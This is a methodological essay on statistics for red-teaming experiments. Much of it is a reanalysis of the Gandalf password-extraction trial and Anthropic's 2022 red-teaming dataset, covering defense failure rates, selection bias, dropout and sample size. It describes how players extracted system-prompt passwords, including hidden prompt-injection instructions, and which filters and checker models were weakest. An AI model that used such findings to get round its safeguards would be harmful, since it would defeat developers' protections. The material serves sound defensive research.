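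The log-rank test, the usual test for a difference between survival curves, can miss one when the curves cross, because early and late differences partly cancel out. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* cites a review of 175 medical studies in which 47 percent had crossing curves, and 70 percent of those used the log-rank test anyway. *Pitfall in the Design and Analysis of Comparative Oncology Trials* describes a lung cancer trial whose planners expected the median time before the disease worsened to rise from 4.3 to 6.6 months with the drug. The curves intertwined for the first four months. The trial reported a hazard ratio of 0.75, which sounds like a substantial benefit, but the medians were 4.3 and 4.5 months.

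### What counts as a success

Each of these measures needs a rule for when an attack has succeeded. In Gandalf, an attack succeeds when the player obtains the password. For most forbidden content, a judge must decide whether a reply counts as a violation, and some replies will be partial or mild violations. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, participants made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The success rate is 63 percent if ambiguous attempts count as failures, 76 percent if the researchers drop them and 80 percent if they count as successes.

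Experimenters also need to check that the targets are actually harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a published set of "harmful" prompts that includes a request for tips on adult dating apps. Answering only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

Using the same judge in every arm isn't always enough. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that the judge mistakes for successes. The expected reported rate is

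TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's replies correctly, but the reported success rates are 46 and 60 percent. The rates differ because the judge recognizes 76 percent of successes and counts 16 percent of failures as successes on the first system, but 90 and 30 percent on the second. A defense could easily cause such a difference by changing how refusals look. If researchers check a sample from each arm by hand, they can estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for that arm and recover the true success rate as (reported rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), which gives 50 percent for both systems.

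Severity can also fall while the success rate stays the same. Suppose 30 of 100 attackers succeed in each arm, but on a ten-point scale of harm the successful attackers' results average 8 without the defense and 3 with it. The success rate shows no effect, but if failures count as zero, the average harm per attacker falls from 2.4 to 0.9.

Researchers should include the failures in this average, because the people who succeed in one arm may differ from those who succeed in the other. If a defense stops every mild violation and no severe ones, the average severity of successful attacks goes up even though total harm goes down. Alternatively, researchers can count only successes above a severity threshold they set beforehand.

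The success rate and the average harm score can move in opposite directions. When Talokar and colleagues gave their attacker hints about which tools GPT-5.1 could use, the success rate fell from 49.8 to 38.6 percent, while the average harm score rose from 31.4 to 36.7 out of 100. Both changes are small enough to be chance. But the researchers also say such splits can occur because some models complete a plan from their own knowledge, without using the tools that the harm score checks for.

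### Active time and clock time

Clock time runs from the start of a session until the red-teamer succeeds, including breaks. Active time counts only the minutes a person spends working. Active time is usually the better measure of effort, but software can only estimate it. Redwood's five-minute inactivity cutoff, for example, may have missed time that contractors spent thinking away from the screen. If a stronger defense makes people think longer between attempts, such a cutoff understates the defense's effect.

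Slow replies can also distort comparisons based on clock time. A filter that adds four seconds to each reply delays an attacker by about 13 minutes over 200 messages. Counting this delay as protection is fair for someone typing in a single window but not for someone running a dozen conversations at once. Researchers can record waiting time separately and report results with and without it.

Counting attempts removes the delay but ignores how long people take to write each one. In the experiment on reasoning time, Zaremba and colleagues reported attempts per success, which doubled at the highest level. If each attempt also took longer at that level, the time per success more than doubled.

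A time limit can also affect the arms unequally, because slower replies leave time for fewer attempts. In tests of two AI coding agents, *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) found that the time limit stopped 12.6 percent of the larger model's runs on one set of tasks but only 0.3 percent of the smaller model's.

### Choosing the outcome and budget in advance

Researchers who decide on these details after seeing the data can choose the ones that give a flattering result. Three time limits, three outcomes (the success rate, the mean time up to the limit and the hazard ratio) and three ways to treat ambiguous replies give 27 possible analyses of the same experiment.

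Researchers can prevent this by registering the plan, which means publishing a dated copy before the first attack. The plan should fix the stopping rule, the time budget, how the clock runs, what counts as a success and how the analysis treats people who quit. Royston and Parmar also want the estimation method fixed in advance, so that analysts don't choose a model after seeing the results. Researchers can still explore other time limits afterwards if they say so.

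Registration doesn't help if the plan turns out to be flawed, for example because the judge made more mistakes in one arm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns that such faults are often impossible to correct afterwards without very detailed records. A timestamped log of every message and reply lets other researchers apply a different time limit or judge the same attacks again.

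## Dropout and selection in a large public trial

Researchers rarely publish enough detail about a red-teaming experiment for others to reanalyze it. One exception is a trial inside Gandalf, a password game made by the AI security company Lakera. About 15,400 people played the trial version between October 1 and November 7, 2024, and sent 279,675 prompts. Pfister and colleagues released these prompts and about 59,500 password guesses.

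Players could quit at any time and had to beat each level to see the next one. The people attacking the later levels were therefore a small, unusually capable subset of those who started, and random assignment at the start does not prevent this.

### How the trial worked

The password is in the model's system prompt, and a player who types it in moves on to the next level.

A computer randomly assigned each player a setting, a model and an order for the three middle levels. In the general setting, the model was an ordinary chatbot. In the summarization setting, it summarized whatever the player sent, so the player had to hide instructions in the text, as in a prompt injection. In the topic setting, it was supposed to talk only about wizards. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, all old by current standards.

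| Level | Defense in the general setting |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | One sentence in the system prompt telling the model not to reveal the password |
| C1, word filter | The same sentence, plus a program that blocks messages containing "password" or "secret" and replies containing the actual password |
| C2, checker | The same sentence, plus a second request to the same model asking whether the reply gives the password away |
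| C3, long prompt | Detailed rules and examples in the system prompt |
| D | The long prompt, the word filter and the checker together |

Everyone played A, then B, then the three C levels in a randomly assigned order, then D. The trial therefore randomized which C defense a player faced first, but not whether the player faced a defense.

### Failure rates by level

The table shows the attacker failure rate, where a session is one player's attempt at one level.

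| Setting and model | A | B | Word filter | Checker | Long prompt | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, GPT-3.5 | 10% | 21% | 52% | 15% | 82% | 81% |
| General, GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 38% | 66% | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| General, GPT-4 | 11% | 20% | 43% | 39% | 93% | 78% |
| Summarization, GPT-3.5 | 10% | 68% | 64% | 43% | 80% | 58% |
| Summarization, GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 81% | 55% | 88% | 92% | 83% |
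| Summarization, GPT-4 | 13% | 53% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 75% |
| Topic, GPT-3.5 | 13% | 34% | 48% | 34% | 58% | 78% |
| Topic, GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 73% | 41% | 75% | 63% | 80% |
| Topic, GPT-4 | 14% | 52% | 44% | 51% | 91% | 88% |

Between 10 and 17 percent of players failed level A, where the model usually reveals the password when asked. Those who succeeded needed 1.3 to 1.5 prompts on average. Most of the players who failed must have misunderstood the game or lost interest, so a failure rate of about 10 percent doesn't show how well a defense works.

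The long prompt did best in the general setting, but not everywhere. With GPT-4o-mini in the topic setting, more players failed against the checker.

Pfister and colleagues also report attacks per success, the average number of prompts that successful players sent on a level. In the general setting with GPT-4, the average was 1.4 on level A, 4.7 on B, 16.4 against the word filter, 13.9 against the checker, 33.9 against the long prompt and 86.6 on level D. This measure leaves out players who quit, so it can be misleading when few people succeed. In the summarization setting with GPT-4o-mini, the average was 46.6 against the long prompt but only 2.0 on level D, which has the most defenses.

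### Costs to ordinary users

Attackers would fail 100 percent of the time against a defense that refuses everything, so the researchers also measured how often each defense blocked harmless messages. They used 1,000 messages from a public collection of chatbot conversations and 60 borderline ones that they wrote to set off the defenses, such as a request to convert the word "BINGO" into a simple code. They sent every message to every combination of level and model in the general setting. A fixed list makes more sense here than for attacks, because ordinary users are not trying to get around the defense.

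| Defense, with GPT-4 | Ordinary messages blocked | Borderline messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Word filter | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Checker | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long prompt | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| D | 1.9% | 26.3% |

These rates exclude messages that the undefended model also refused. The word filter blocked anyone who mentioned a password, including someone asking how to protect one. In this setting, the long prompt stopped more attackers and blocked fewer users than the filter did.

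The long prompt also made GPT-4's typical reply to an ordinary message about 15 percent shorter than the undefended model's. The one-sentence instruction shortened it by about 2 percent. Counting refusals doesn't measure this effect. Shorter answers aren't always worse, but a developer would want to know about the change.

Level D contains the same word filter as C1, yet it blocked fewer ordinary messages. The difference could be due to chance or to the passwords, because the filter blocks any reply that happens to contain the password. Lakera's page for a published subsample shows 18 levels, counting each setting separately, and 18 passwords, so each level probably had its own. If so, the passwords could also explain some of the difference in failure rates between levels, and no reanalysis could separate their effect from that of the defenses.

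### Combining defenses and locking out repeat offenders

Pfister and colleagues tested whether the middle defenses caught different attacks. They took the last prompt from each middle-level session in the general and topic settings, removed duplicates and prompts that level B blocked, and sent the rest to all three defenses. Only 14.5 percent of these prompts were blocked by all three. Blocking a prompt whenever at least one defense blocked it would have stopped 87 percent.

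The same rule would have let through only 62 percent of the borderline user messages, while requiring all three defenses to agree would have let through 99 percent. To weigh these costs against security, the researchers used the score

(1 − λ) × share of attacks blocked + λ × share of user messages let through

where λ is how much the developer cares about users. If λ is 0.5, blocking on any objection scores 0.75, requiring all three to agree scores 0.57, and the best rule, which lies in between, scores 0.79.

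The researchers also considered ending a session after a fixed number of blocked prompts. To test this, they took successful sessions whose final prompt got past all three middle defenses and replayed every earlier prompt. Locking players out after three blocks by the combined defense would have stopped 75 percent of these attackers, because most had set off a defense several times before finding a prompt that worked.

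The cost depends on who the users are. If a defense independently blocks each harmless message with probability p, the chance that a user sending L messages stays below T blocks is

Σ C(L, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to T − 1

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages out of L. With GPT-4 and level D, p is 1.9 percent for ordinary messages, so a three-block limit would lock out fewer than 1 in 1,000 users who send ten messages. For borderline messages, p is 26.3 percent, and the limit would lock out about half of the users. A company that helps people with lost passwords would have many users of the second kind.

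All these gains come from replaying prompts by players who never faced a lockout. Most of the prompts came from people attacking one defense at a time. If real attackers knew that three blocks would end the session, they would probably try fewer obvious tricks or open a new account.

### Why the combined defense looks weaker than one of its parts

In the general setting with GPT-4, 93 percent of players failed against the long prompt, but only 78 percent failed against level D, which adds two more defenses to the same long prompt. The failure rate was lower at level D because players reached it only after beating all three middle levels. The extra defenses are very unlikely to have made the password easier to extract.

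An invented example with similar numbers shows how this works. Suppose 100 players face the long prompt. Ten are experts, who beat it 60 percent of the time, and 90 are novices, who beat it 1 percent of the time. About 6.9 players succeed, so the failure rate is 93 percent. Those 6.9 players, 6 of them experts, go on to the combined defense. Experts beat it 25 percent of the time and novices never do, so about 1.5 players succeed and the failure rate is 78 percent. If all 100 players had faced the combined defense, 2.5 would have succeeded, for a failure rate of 97.5 percent.

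Statisticians call this selection bias. In *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) warn that researchers often distort experiments by dropping or grouping people according to what happened after random assignment. Beating the middle levels is such an event. Players who got that far also had more practice, and any carryover from the long prompt would have helped them against level D.

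Level D had a lower failure rate than the long prompt in six of the nine combinations of setting and model. The word filter and the checker each add a defense to level B, but they also had lower failure rates than level B in seven of 18 comparisons. With GPT-3.5 in the general setting, 21 percent failed level B and 15 percent failed the checker. The people who couldn't beat level B had already left, so subtracting its failure rate from a middle level's doesn't give the effect of the added defense.

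The trial could have measured that effect by adding another middle level that repeated level B with a new password. Players who met this level first would have been a comparison group for those who met a defense first. Including the combined defense in the random order would have allowed a fair comparison with its parts.

### What the 2.9 percent figure measures

Pfister and colleagues also write that 2.9 percent of level D players in the general setting beat the level. This conflicts with their own failure rates, which imply success rates of 19 percent with GPT-3.5, 0 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 22 percent with GPT-4.

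The 2.9 percent comes from dividing 0.7 by 24.4. According to the paper, 0.7 percent of players in the general setting beat level D, and 24.4 percent beat all three middle levels. But the second figure can't be right as described. If 89.3 percent of players beat level A, 62.4 percent beat level B and 24.4 percent beat three more levels each, the average player beat at least

0.893 + 0.624 + 3 × 0.244 + 0.007 = 2.26 levels

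The paper's averages for the general setting are only 1.95 levels with GPT-3.5, 1.50 with GPT-4o-mini and 1.73 with GPT-4. The 24.4 percent makes much more sense as the share of players who beat at least one middle level. Most of those players never saw level D, so 2.9 percent greatly understates the success rate among those who played it.

Multiplying the success rates for the earlier levels suggests that about 2 percent of GPT-4 players in the general setting reached level D. Based on the assignment weights, there were roughly 500 to 1,050 GPT-4 players in that setting, so the 78 percent failure rate may describe only 10 to 20 people.

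### Comparing the middle defenses fairly

Pfister and colleagues write that the randomized design allows direct comparisons of the middle levels. This is true of the first middle level each player met, but players reached the second only if they had beaten the first, and the published rates combine all three positions.

Suppose 200 players have beaten level B, and the only two middle levels are defended by a word filter and a long prompt. Half the players start with the filter and half with the long prompt, and each half contains 20 experts and 80 novices. Every expert and half the novices beat the filter, but only 30 percent of experts and no novices beat the long prompt.

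| Defense | Failed when met first | Failed when met second | Failed in all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 40 of 106 (38%) |
| Long prompt | 94 of 100 (94%) | 54 of 60 (90%) | 148 of 160 (93%) |

Players who face the filter second are all experts, because they have already beaten the long prompt, while most players who face the long prompt second are novices who have beaten only the filter. Combining results from both positions makes both defenses look weaker than they are against a typical player, but only slightly, because so few people get past the long prompt.

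For GPT-4 in the general setting, selection of this kind could easily explain the gap between the word filter (43 percent) and the checker (39 percent), but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between those two defenses and the long prompt (93 percent).

A reanalysis that used only each player's first middle level would remove this problem, along with carryover from the other middle levels. For each prompt, Lakera's subsample records the time, player code, model, setting, defense and the player's order of levels. It usually keeps at most two prompts per player per level, which is too few to calculate failure rates. If the full dataset has the same fields, the reanalysis would be simple, though it would discard every later session.

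### Players who quit

Dropout can ruin an online experiment even when people don't have to qualify for the next stage. Zhou and Fishbach (2016), in *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, found that 30 to 50 percent of participants quit some standard psychology experiments, and that the rate differed between conditions. To show the danger, they produced a false finding that people lose weight by imagining putting on eyeliner, compared with imagining using aftershave. According to Pacific Standard's *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*, women made up 43 percent of the people who finished the eyeliner version and 30 percent of those who finished the aftershave version. Women weigh less on average, so the eyeliner group's larger share of women lowered its average weight.

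Pfister and colleagues avoided this error by counting people who quit as failures. Everyone who attacked a level stays in the calculation, so the groups that met each middle defense first remain comparable. But players could quit at any time, so the failure rate only measures how often they did so before getting the password.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes a similar choice. In one experiment, 32 people quit during a conversation with an AI that argued against a conspiracy theory, compared with 3 during an unrelated conversation and none while reading a list of facts. The main analysis assumed that people who quit had not changed their minds. The researchers then calculated the range of effects that other patterns of dropout could have produced.

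That approach helps little with Gandalf, because every failure is someone who quit. In the general setting, 7 percent of GPT-4 players beat the long prompt. Without assumptions about the rest, the share who would eventually have beaten it could be anything from 7 to 100 percent. A survival curve based on the number of prompts would narrow this range, but people who quit in frustration would bias it. A more modest reanalysis could compare how many prompts people sent before giving up on each defense. If players gave up on the long prompt after sending five prompts and on the word filter after sending 20, discouragement would probably explain part of the gap.

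Anyone in the trial could also switch to the ordinary game, which Lakera describes as having seven levels and no limit on messages. Even when the trial was the default for every visitor, only about 30 percent of all prompts went to trial levels. People who left before sending a prompt had not seen their model or a middle defense in action, so they could not have been reacting to either. They had seen the description of level A, which differed in the summarization setting, so this early dropout is more likely to bias comparisons between settings than comparisons between models or middle defenses. Someone who left later, in the middle of a hard level, counts as a failure even if they went on to beat several levels of the ordinary game.

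### Comparing models after unequal dropout

Comparing models at the middle levels is harder. In the general setting, 80 percent of GPT-4 players beat level B, compared with 62 percent of GPT-4o-mini players, so the GPT-4o-mini players who remained were probably more skilled. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the trial can only show how much security each middle level adds to level B.

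Economists and political scientists deal with similar gaps by calculating bounds. *Randomization Inference For the Always-Reporter Average Treatment Effect* (2026) describes the idea as estimating the effect only for people who would have supplied an outcome under either treatment. In Gandalf, these are the players who would have beaten level B with either model. Nobody can identify them individually, but we can limit the possibilities by assuming that anyone who can beat level B with GPT-4o-mini could also beat it with GPT-4.

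If 1,000 players play level B with each model, 800 go on to the middle levels with GPT-4 and 620 with GPT-4o-mini. Under the assumption, the 800 are about 620 people who would have continued with either model and 180 who continued only because they had GPT-4. At the published failure rate of 43 percent, 456 of the 800 beat the word filter.

The failure rate among the other 620 players depends on how many of the 180 extra players succeeded. It is 55 percent if all 180 did (276 of the 620 succeeded) and 26 percent if none did (456 of the 620 succeeded). With GPT-4o-mini, 66 percent of players failed, so the failure rate among comparable players was roughly 10 to 40 points higher than with GPT-4. The raw gap of 23 points lies inside that range.

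These bounds ignore sampling error and use the published rates, which combine all positions. A proper version would use only first middle levels, but it would still depend on the assumption about level B, which might fail for a player whose favorite trick works only on GPT-4o-mini.

Outcomes that include everyone assigned to a model or setting, such as the average number of levels each player beat, don't require this assumption. With GPT-4, players beat an average of 1.73 levels in the general setting, 1.37 in the topic setting and 1.28 in the summarization setting. The settings ranked in the same order with the other two models. Narrowing what a model is allowed to do probably made the password harder to extract, although the details of the defenses also differed between settings.

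### Assignment weights that changed midway

At first, the computer assigned GPT-3.5 to 60 percent of players, GPT-4o-mini to 30 percent and GPT-4 to 10 percent. It chose each setting with equal probability. On October 23, the researchers checked which combinations were short of data and changed the probabilities. From then on, 25 percent of players got GPT-3.5 and 37.5 percent got each of the other two models. The general setting's share fell from 33 to 18 percent.

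This creates bias if the players also changed over time, for example because people had begun sharing tricks online. Suppose the three models are equally hard to attack, but 40 percent of players succeed before the change and 60 percent after it. With 1,000 players in each period, 390 of the 850 GPT-3.5 players succeed, or 46 percent, compared with 265 of the 475 GPT-4 players, or 56 percent. GPT-4 looks easier to attack only because a larger share of its players arrived after the change.

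The remedy is to compare the models within each period and then average the differences. Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2026), in *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends*, write this for medical trials as

Σ wₛ × (average outcome for treatment in period s − average outcome for control in period s)

where the weights wₛ add up to 1 and can be each period's share of participants. In the example, both differences are zero, so the estimate is zero whatever the weights. The Gandalf data need only two periods, since the weights changed once. Trials that keep adjusting their weights as results come in have a harder problem, and *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* reports that large time trends then produce more false positives.

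The change also gave the settings slightly different mixes of models. If the same number of people played before and after it, about 48 percent of players in the general setting had GPT-3.5, compared with 40 percent in the summarization setting. This affects comparisons of success rates that pool the three models, such as the 62.4 percent of players who beat level B in the general setting and the 25.6 percent who did so in the summarization setting. Separate averages for each model avoid this problem.

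The order of the middle levels stayed uniformly random throughout, so the change does not bias comparisons between defenses for a given model and setting. Under *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting standard for medical trials, researchers should disclose any change in how they assign participants. Pfister and colleagues gave the date, the reason and the new weights, which makes the correction possible.

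### A second password in the prompt

From October 1 to October 21, the long prompt in the general setting contained an incorrect password, "OCTOPODES," as well as the real one. A player could have extracted the wrong word, typed it in, been told it was wrong and given up. The researchers believe the error had no significant impact, but they did not investigate. The error was present for more than half of the trial's 38 days and may have made the long prompt look stronger than it was.

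Much of this could be settled with the public data. The simplest fix is to recalculate the failure rate using only sessions that began after the correction. The list of guesses allows a more direct check, because it should show how many players entered the wrong password and never found the right one. The error does not affect the other defenses, and it can't explain the selection pattern, because level D also had a lower failure rate than the long prompt with all three models in the summarization setting.

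### Descriptions and unequal effort

Gandalf did not blind its players to the defenses. The description of the checker mentioned an AI model that censors answers, and the description of the long prompt ended with "You won't get me this time!" Every player on a given level in the same setting saw the same text, so reanalysis can't separate the effect of a defense from the effect of its description. The trial still fairly compares each defense and description as a pair, but a company would want that comparison only if it planned to describe its defenses to users.

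The researchers also put more work into the long prompt than into the checker, and they warn against drawing general conclusions about which type of defense is stronger. The checker was handicapped because it ran on the same model as the chatbot, so a trick that fooled one would often fool the other. A first-level reanalysis could establish that this particular long prompt beat this particular checker in the general setting, but no reanalysis can show how a better checker would have performed. A fairer comparison would give both defenses the same development time and, as Redwood did with its classifiers, tune them to burden ordinary users equally before any attacks began.

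## Sample size and statistical analysis

Gandalf had thousands of players, but few reached its last level. Most experiments with human red-teamers start with a few dozen people. Researchers therefore need to work out beforehand how large a study must be to detect the effect they care about.

The sample size calculation balances two errors. A false positive means concluding that a useless defense works. Researchers conventionally accept a 5 percent chance of this error, called the significance level. A miss means failing to detect a defense that works. The chance of avoiding a miss is called power, and researchers commonly aim for 80 percent.

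### How many sessions a comparison needs

Let p₁ be the true success rate against the undefended model and p₂ the rate against the defended one. The number of independent sessions needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from 80 percent power. Together, before rounding, they give a squared sum of 7.85. The square brackets hold the variance of one session's outcome in each arm. If a defense lowers success from 40 to 20 percent, each arm needs

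7.85 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.20² = 78.5, or 79 sessions

If it lowers success from 5 to 1 percent, each arm needs

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0099) / 0.04² = 281.6, or 282 sessions

Although the defense in the 5 percent example stops four fifths of successes and the other stops only half, the 5 percent example needs a study more than three times as large because the success rates differ by only 4 percentage points.

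Published studies often fall short of these numbers. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an automated test, ran 20 injections that claimed authority and 20 that were neutrally worded. The first kind worked 60 percent of the time and the second 25 percent, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). For a gap of that size, the formula gives 28 runs of each. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) used 40 runs per condition and reports that this gave only a 21 percent chance of distinguishing a 10 percent success rate from zero. A null result from a study of that size is weak evidence that two defenses are equally good.

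Researchers who record when each success happens can use Schoenfeld's formula, which *A sample size planning approach* sets out. It gives the number of successes needed in both arms together:

D = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [q(1 − q) × (ln HR)²]

Here q is the share of attackers in one arm and HR is the hazard ratio. In the earlier example, where a defense doubles the average attack time from 20 to 40 minutes, HR is 0.5. With equal arms, the study needs

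7.85 / (0.25 × 0.693²) = 65.3, or about 65 successes

To convert successes into attackers, researchers divide by the share of attackers they expect to succeed. The table does this for three time limits.

| Time limit | Succeed, both arms together | Attackers per arm, using times | Attackers per arm, using success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 31% | 107 | 109 |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 51 | 54 |
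| 120 minutes | 97% | 34 | 175 |

At the shorter time limits, the two methods need about the same number of people. After two hours, nearly everyone has broken both models, so most of the remaining information is in how long they took to do so.

### Why repeated attempts count for less

These numbers assume that sessions are independent, but sessions by the same person usually aren't. Someone who finds a cover story that works will use it again. Researchers who see ten successes with it learn a lot about that person and that cover story, but much less about attackers in general.

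The intracluster correlation (ICC) is the variance between people divided by the total variance, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* defines it for patients grouped by clinic. It is 0 if everyone has the same chance of success and 1 if each person either always succeeds or always fails. With an average success rate of 40 percent and an ICC of 0.3, individual success rates have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.24), or 27 points. A fairly strong attacker, one standard deviation above average, would succeed 67 percent of the time, and a fairly weak one, one standard deviation below, would succeed 13 percent of the time.

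If each person stays in one arm and contributes m sessions, the required number of sessions grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With ten sessions each and an ICC of 0.3, this is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 79 sessions per arm become about 292, which takes 30 people per arm. (When each person attacks both models, the correlation helps instead.)

| Sessions per person | People per arm | Sessions per arm |
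|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 79 |
| 5 | 35 | 175 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 |
| 20 | 27 | 540 |
| 100 | 25 | 2,500 |

Increasing the number of sessions per person from one to five reduces the required sample by 44 people per arm, while increasing it from 20 to 100 reduces the sample by only two. No number of sessions can bring the requirement below 24 people, because extra sessions only give a better measurement of the same individuals.

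The ICC of 0.3 is an assumption. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most published values lie between 0 and 0.20, but those are for different people in the same class or clinic, and repeated sessions by one person are probably more alike. A pilot study can give a rough estimate of the ICC.

In the example with ten sessions per attacker, an analysis that treated all 300 sessions per arm as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. A useless defense would then appear to have a significant effect in about 31 percent of experiments instead of 5 percent. The problem also arises without human attackers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analyzed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

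Zhang and colleagues recruited seven experts, who submitted 2,894 attack strategies. If the ICC were 0.3, these strategies would estimate the success rate of experts in general no more precisely than one independent attempt from each of 23 experts.

### Anthropic's 2022 dataset

An early red-teaming study at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used random assignment, but its data were heavily clustered. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers, collected between November 2021 and June 2022. The models it tested are now only of historical interest.

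In each attack, a worker held a short conversation with a model and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the model gave two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. Workers then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers assigned workers at random to four types of model, each in three sizes, and did not tell them which model they were attacking.

| Type of model | Defense | Attacks |
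|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 5,152 |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies and a scoring model keeps the two least harmful | 3,981 |
| Reinforcement learning | Further training to earn high marks from the scoring model | 7,871 |

About 50 workers produced roughly 80 percent of the attacks, averaging about 620 each, while the others averaged 28. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, changing only the group and the term's first letter.

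Such concentration makes the design effect larger than a calculation from the average number of attacks per worker would give. Workers made 120 attacks on average, but a randomly chosen attack comes from a worker who made about 500. With an ICC of only 0.05, the design effect for an overall success rate would be about 26, and the 38,961 attacks would carry as much information as 1,500 independent ones. Using the average of 120 would give 5,600 instead. Comparisons between models lose less precision if the same workers attacked several of them.

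Rejection sampling was the hardest defense to beat, by the workers' own ratings. Ganguli and colleagues thought this might be because the model tended to avoid answering. The prompted model did no better than the plain one, although this kind of prompting had seemed to work well in earlier tests with fixed prompts.

The researchers also used the scoring model to rate how harmful each conversation was. By that measure, larger models trained with reinforcement learning were harder to attack, and the largest matched rejection sampling. But rejection sampling used the same scoring model to pick replies, and reinforcement learning used it as the training target, so its ratings were not an independent test of either defense. The workers' ratings show no clear trend with size.

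Those ratings were noisy too. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and agreement among them and the original worker was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49. More data would average out random disagreement but not a scoring model's bias. *Comparison requires valid measurement* makes this distinction between sampling variation and systematic mismeasurement.

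Workers also could not have been randomly assigned to every defense from the start, because two defenses use a scoring model that the researchers built from attacks on the largest prompted model. Workers who attacked those two may have had more practice. Comparing models only within periods when all of them were available would remove this problem, and also the one caused by Gandalf's changing weights.

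### Random effects for attackers and tasks

Ganguli and colleagues checked whether a few prolific or unusually skilled workers had driven the results by fitting a mixed model, which estimates the effect of a defense while allowing for differences between people. Tasks differ too, and a version that covers both is

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ × defended + aᵢ + tⱼ

P is the chance that attacker i succeeds on task j, and "defended" is 1 if the system is defended and 0 if not. The attacker's skill is aᵢ and the easiness of the task is tⱼ. Both are random effects, which means the model treats the attackers and tasks as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. The left side is the log odds of success, which keeps P between 0 and 1.

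If a defense lowers an average attacker's success rate on an average task from 40 to 20 percent, then β₁ is −0.98. For a stronger attacker with aᵢ = 1, the same β₁ lowers the rate from 64 to 40 percent.

Leaving out task effects would make results look more general than they are. An experiment with a thousand attackers and five forbidden questions provides good evidence about only those five questions. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that different defenses against automated attacks tended to fail on the same harmful requests. Excluding pairs of defenses that included the strongest filter, 71 percent of that association disappeared once they accounted for how easily each request got past the undefended model.

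Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people who each respond to 40 words. Each response takes about a second, but if each attack takes half an hour, 1,600 attacks would take 800 hours per arm, so red-teaming studies need effects much larger than those psychologists usually look for.

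The equation above also assumes that a defense shifts every attacker's log odds by the same amount. Random slopes relax this assumption by giving each attacker a separate β₁. They matter if a filter stops some attackers and barely affects others, but a dozen attackers provide too little data to estimate that variation well. Ganguli and colleagues gave each worker a separate starting level but not a separate effect, and their main results held.

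Because no simple formula gives the power of a mixed model, researchers estimate it by simulation. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) explains how. Researchers generate data with a known effect and realistic variation between people and tasks, run the planned analysis, and repeat this many times. The power is the share of runs that detect the effect. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), which compares human and AI attackers, used 1,000 simulated datasets for each sample size considered and took the variation from a pilot study. The researchers later had to exclude 24 percent of their data, more than they expected, but they had planned a large enough sample that the remaining data were sufficient. At the same exclusion rate, a study that needs 79 usable sessions per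 arm should plan for 104.

### Randomization tests for small studies

A mixed model relies on assumptions that are hard to check with 20 attackers, so researchers can instead use a randomization test, which relies mainly on the random assignment itself. If the defense had no effect, each attacker would have got the same result in either arm. Researchers can therefore recalculate the difference between the arms for every assignment the computer could have made. The p-value is the share of these assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

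Suppose eight teams take part, four in each arm, and every team facing the undefended model extracts more answers than any team facing the defended one. There are 70 ways to split eight teams into two groups of four. If only the actual split and the same split with the arms swapped produce a difference this large, the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. With only four teams, two in each arm, there are six possible splits, so the p-value can't fall below 2/6, or 0.33, and the experiment can't reach the 5 percent significance level even if the defense is perfect.

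The reshuffling has to follow the original assignment procedure. If the computer assigned whole days, researchers must reshuffle whole days, because shuffling individual attempts would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

### Many comparisons

An experiment with four defenses and an undefended model allows ten pairwise comparisons. If all five models were equally hard to attack and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent.

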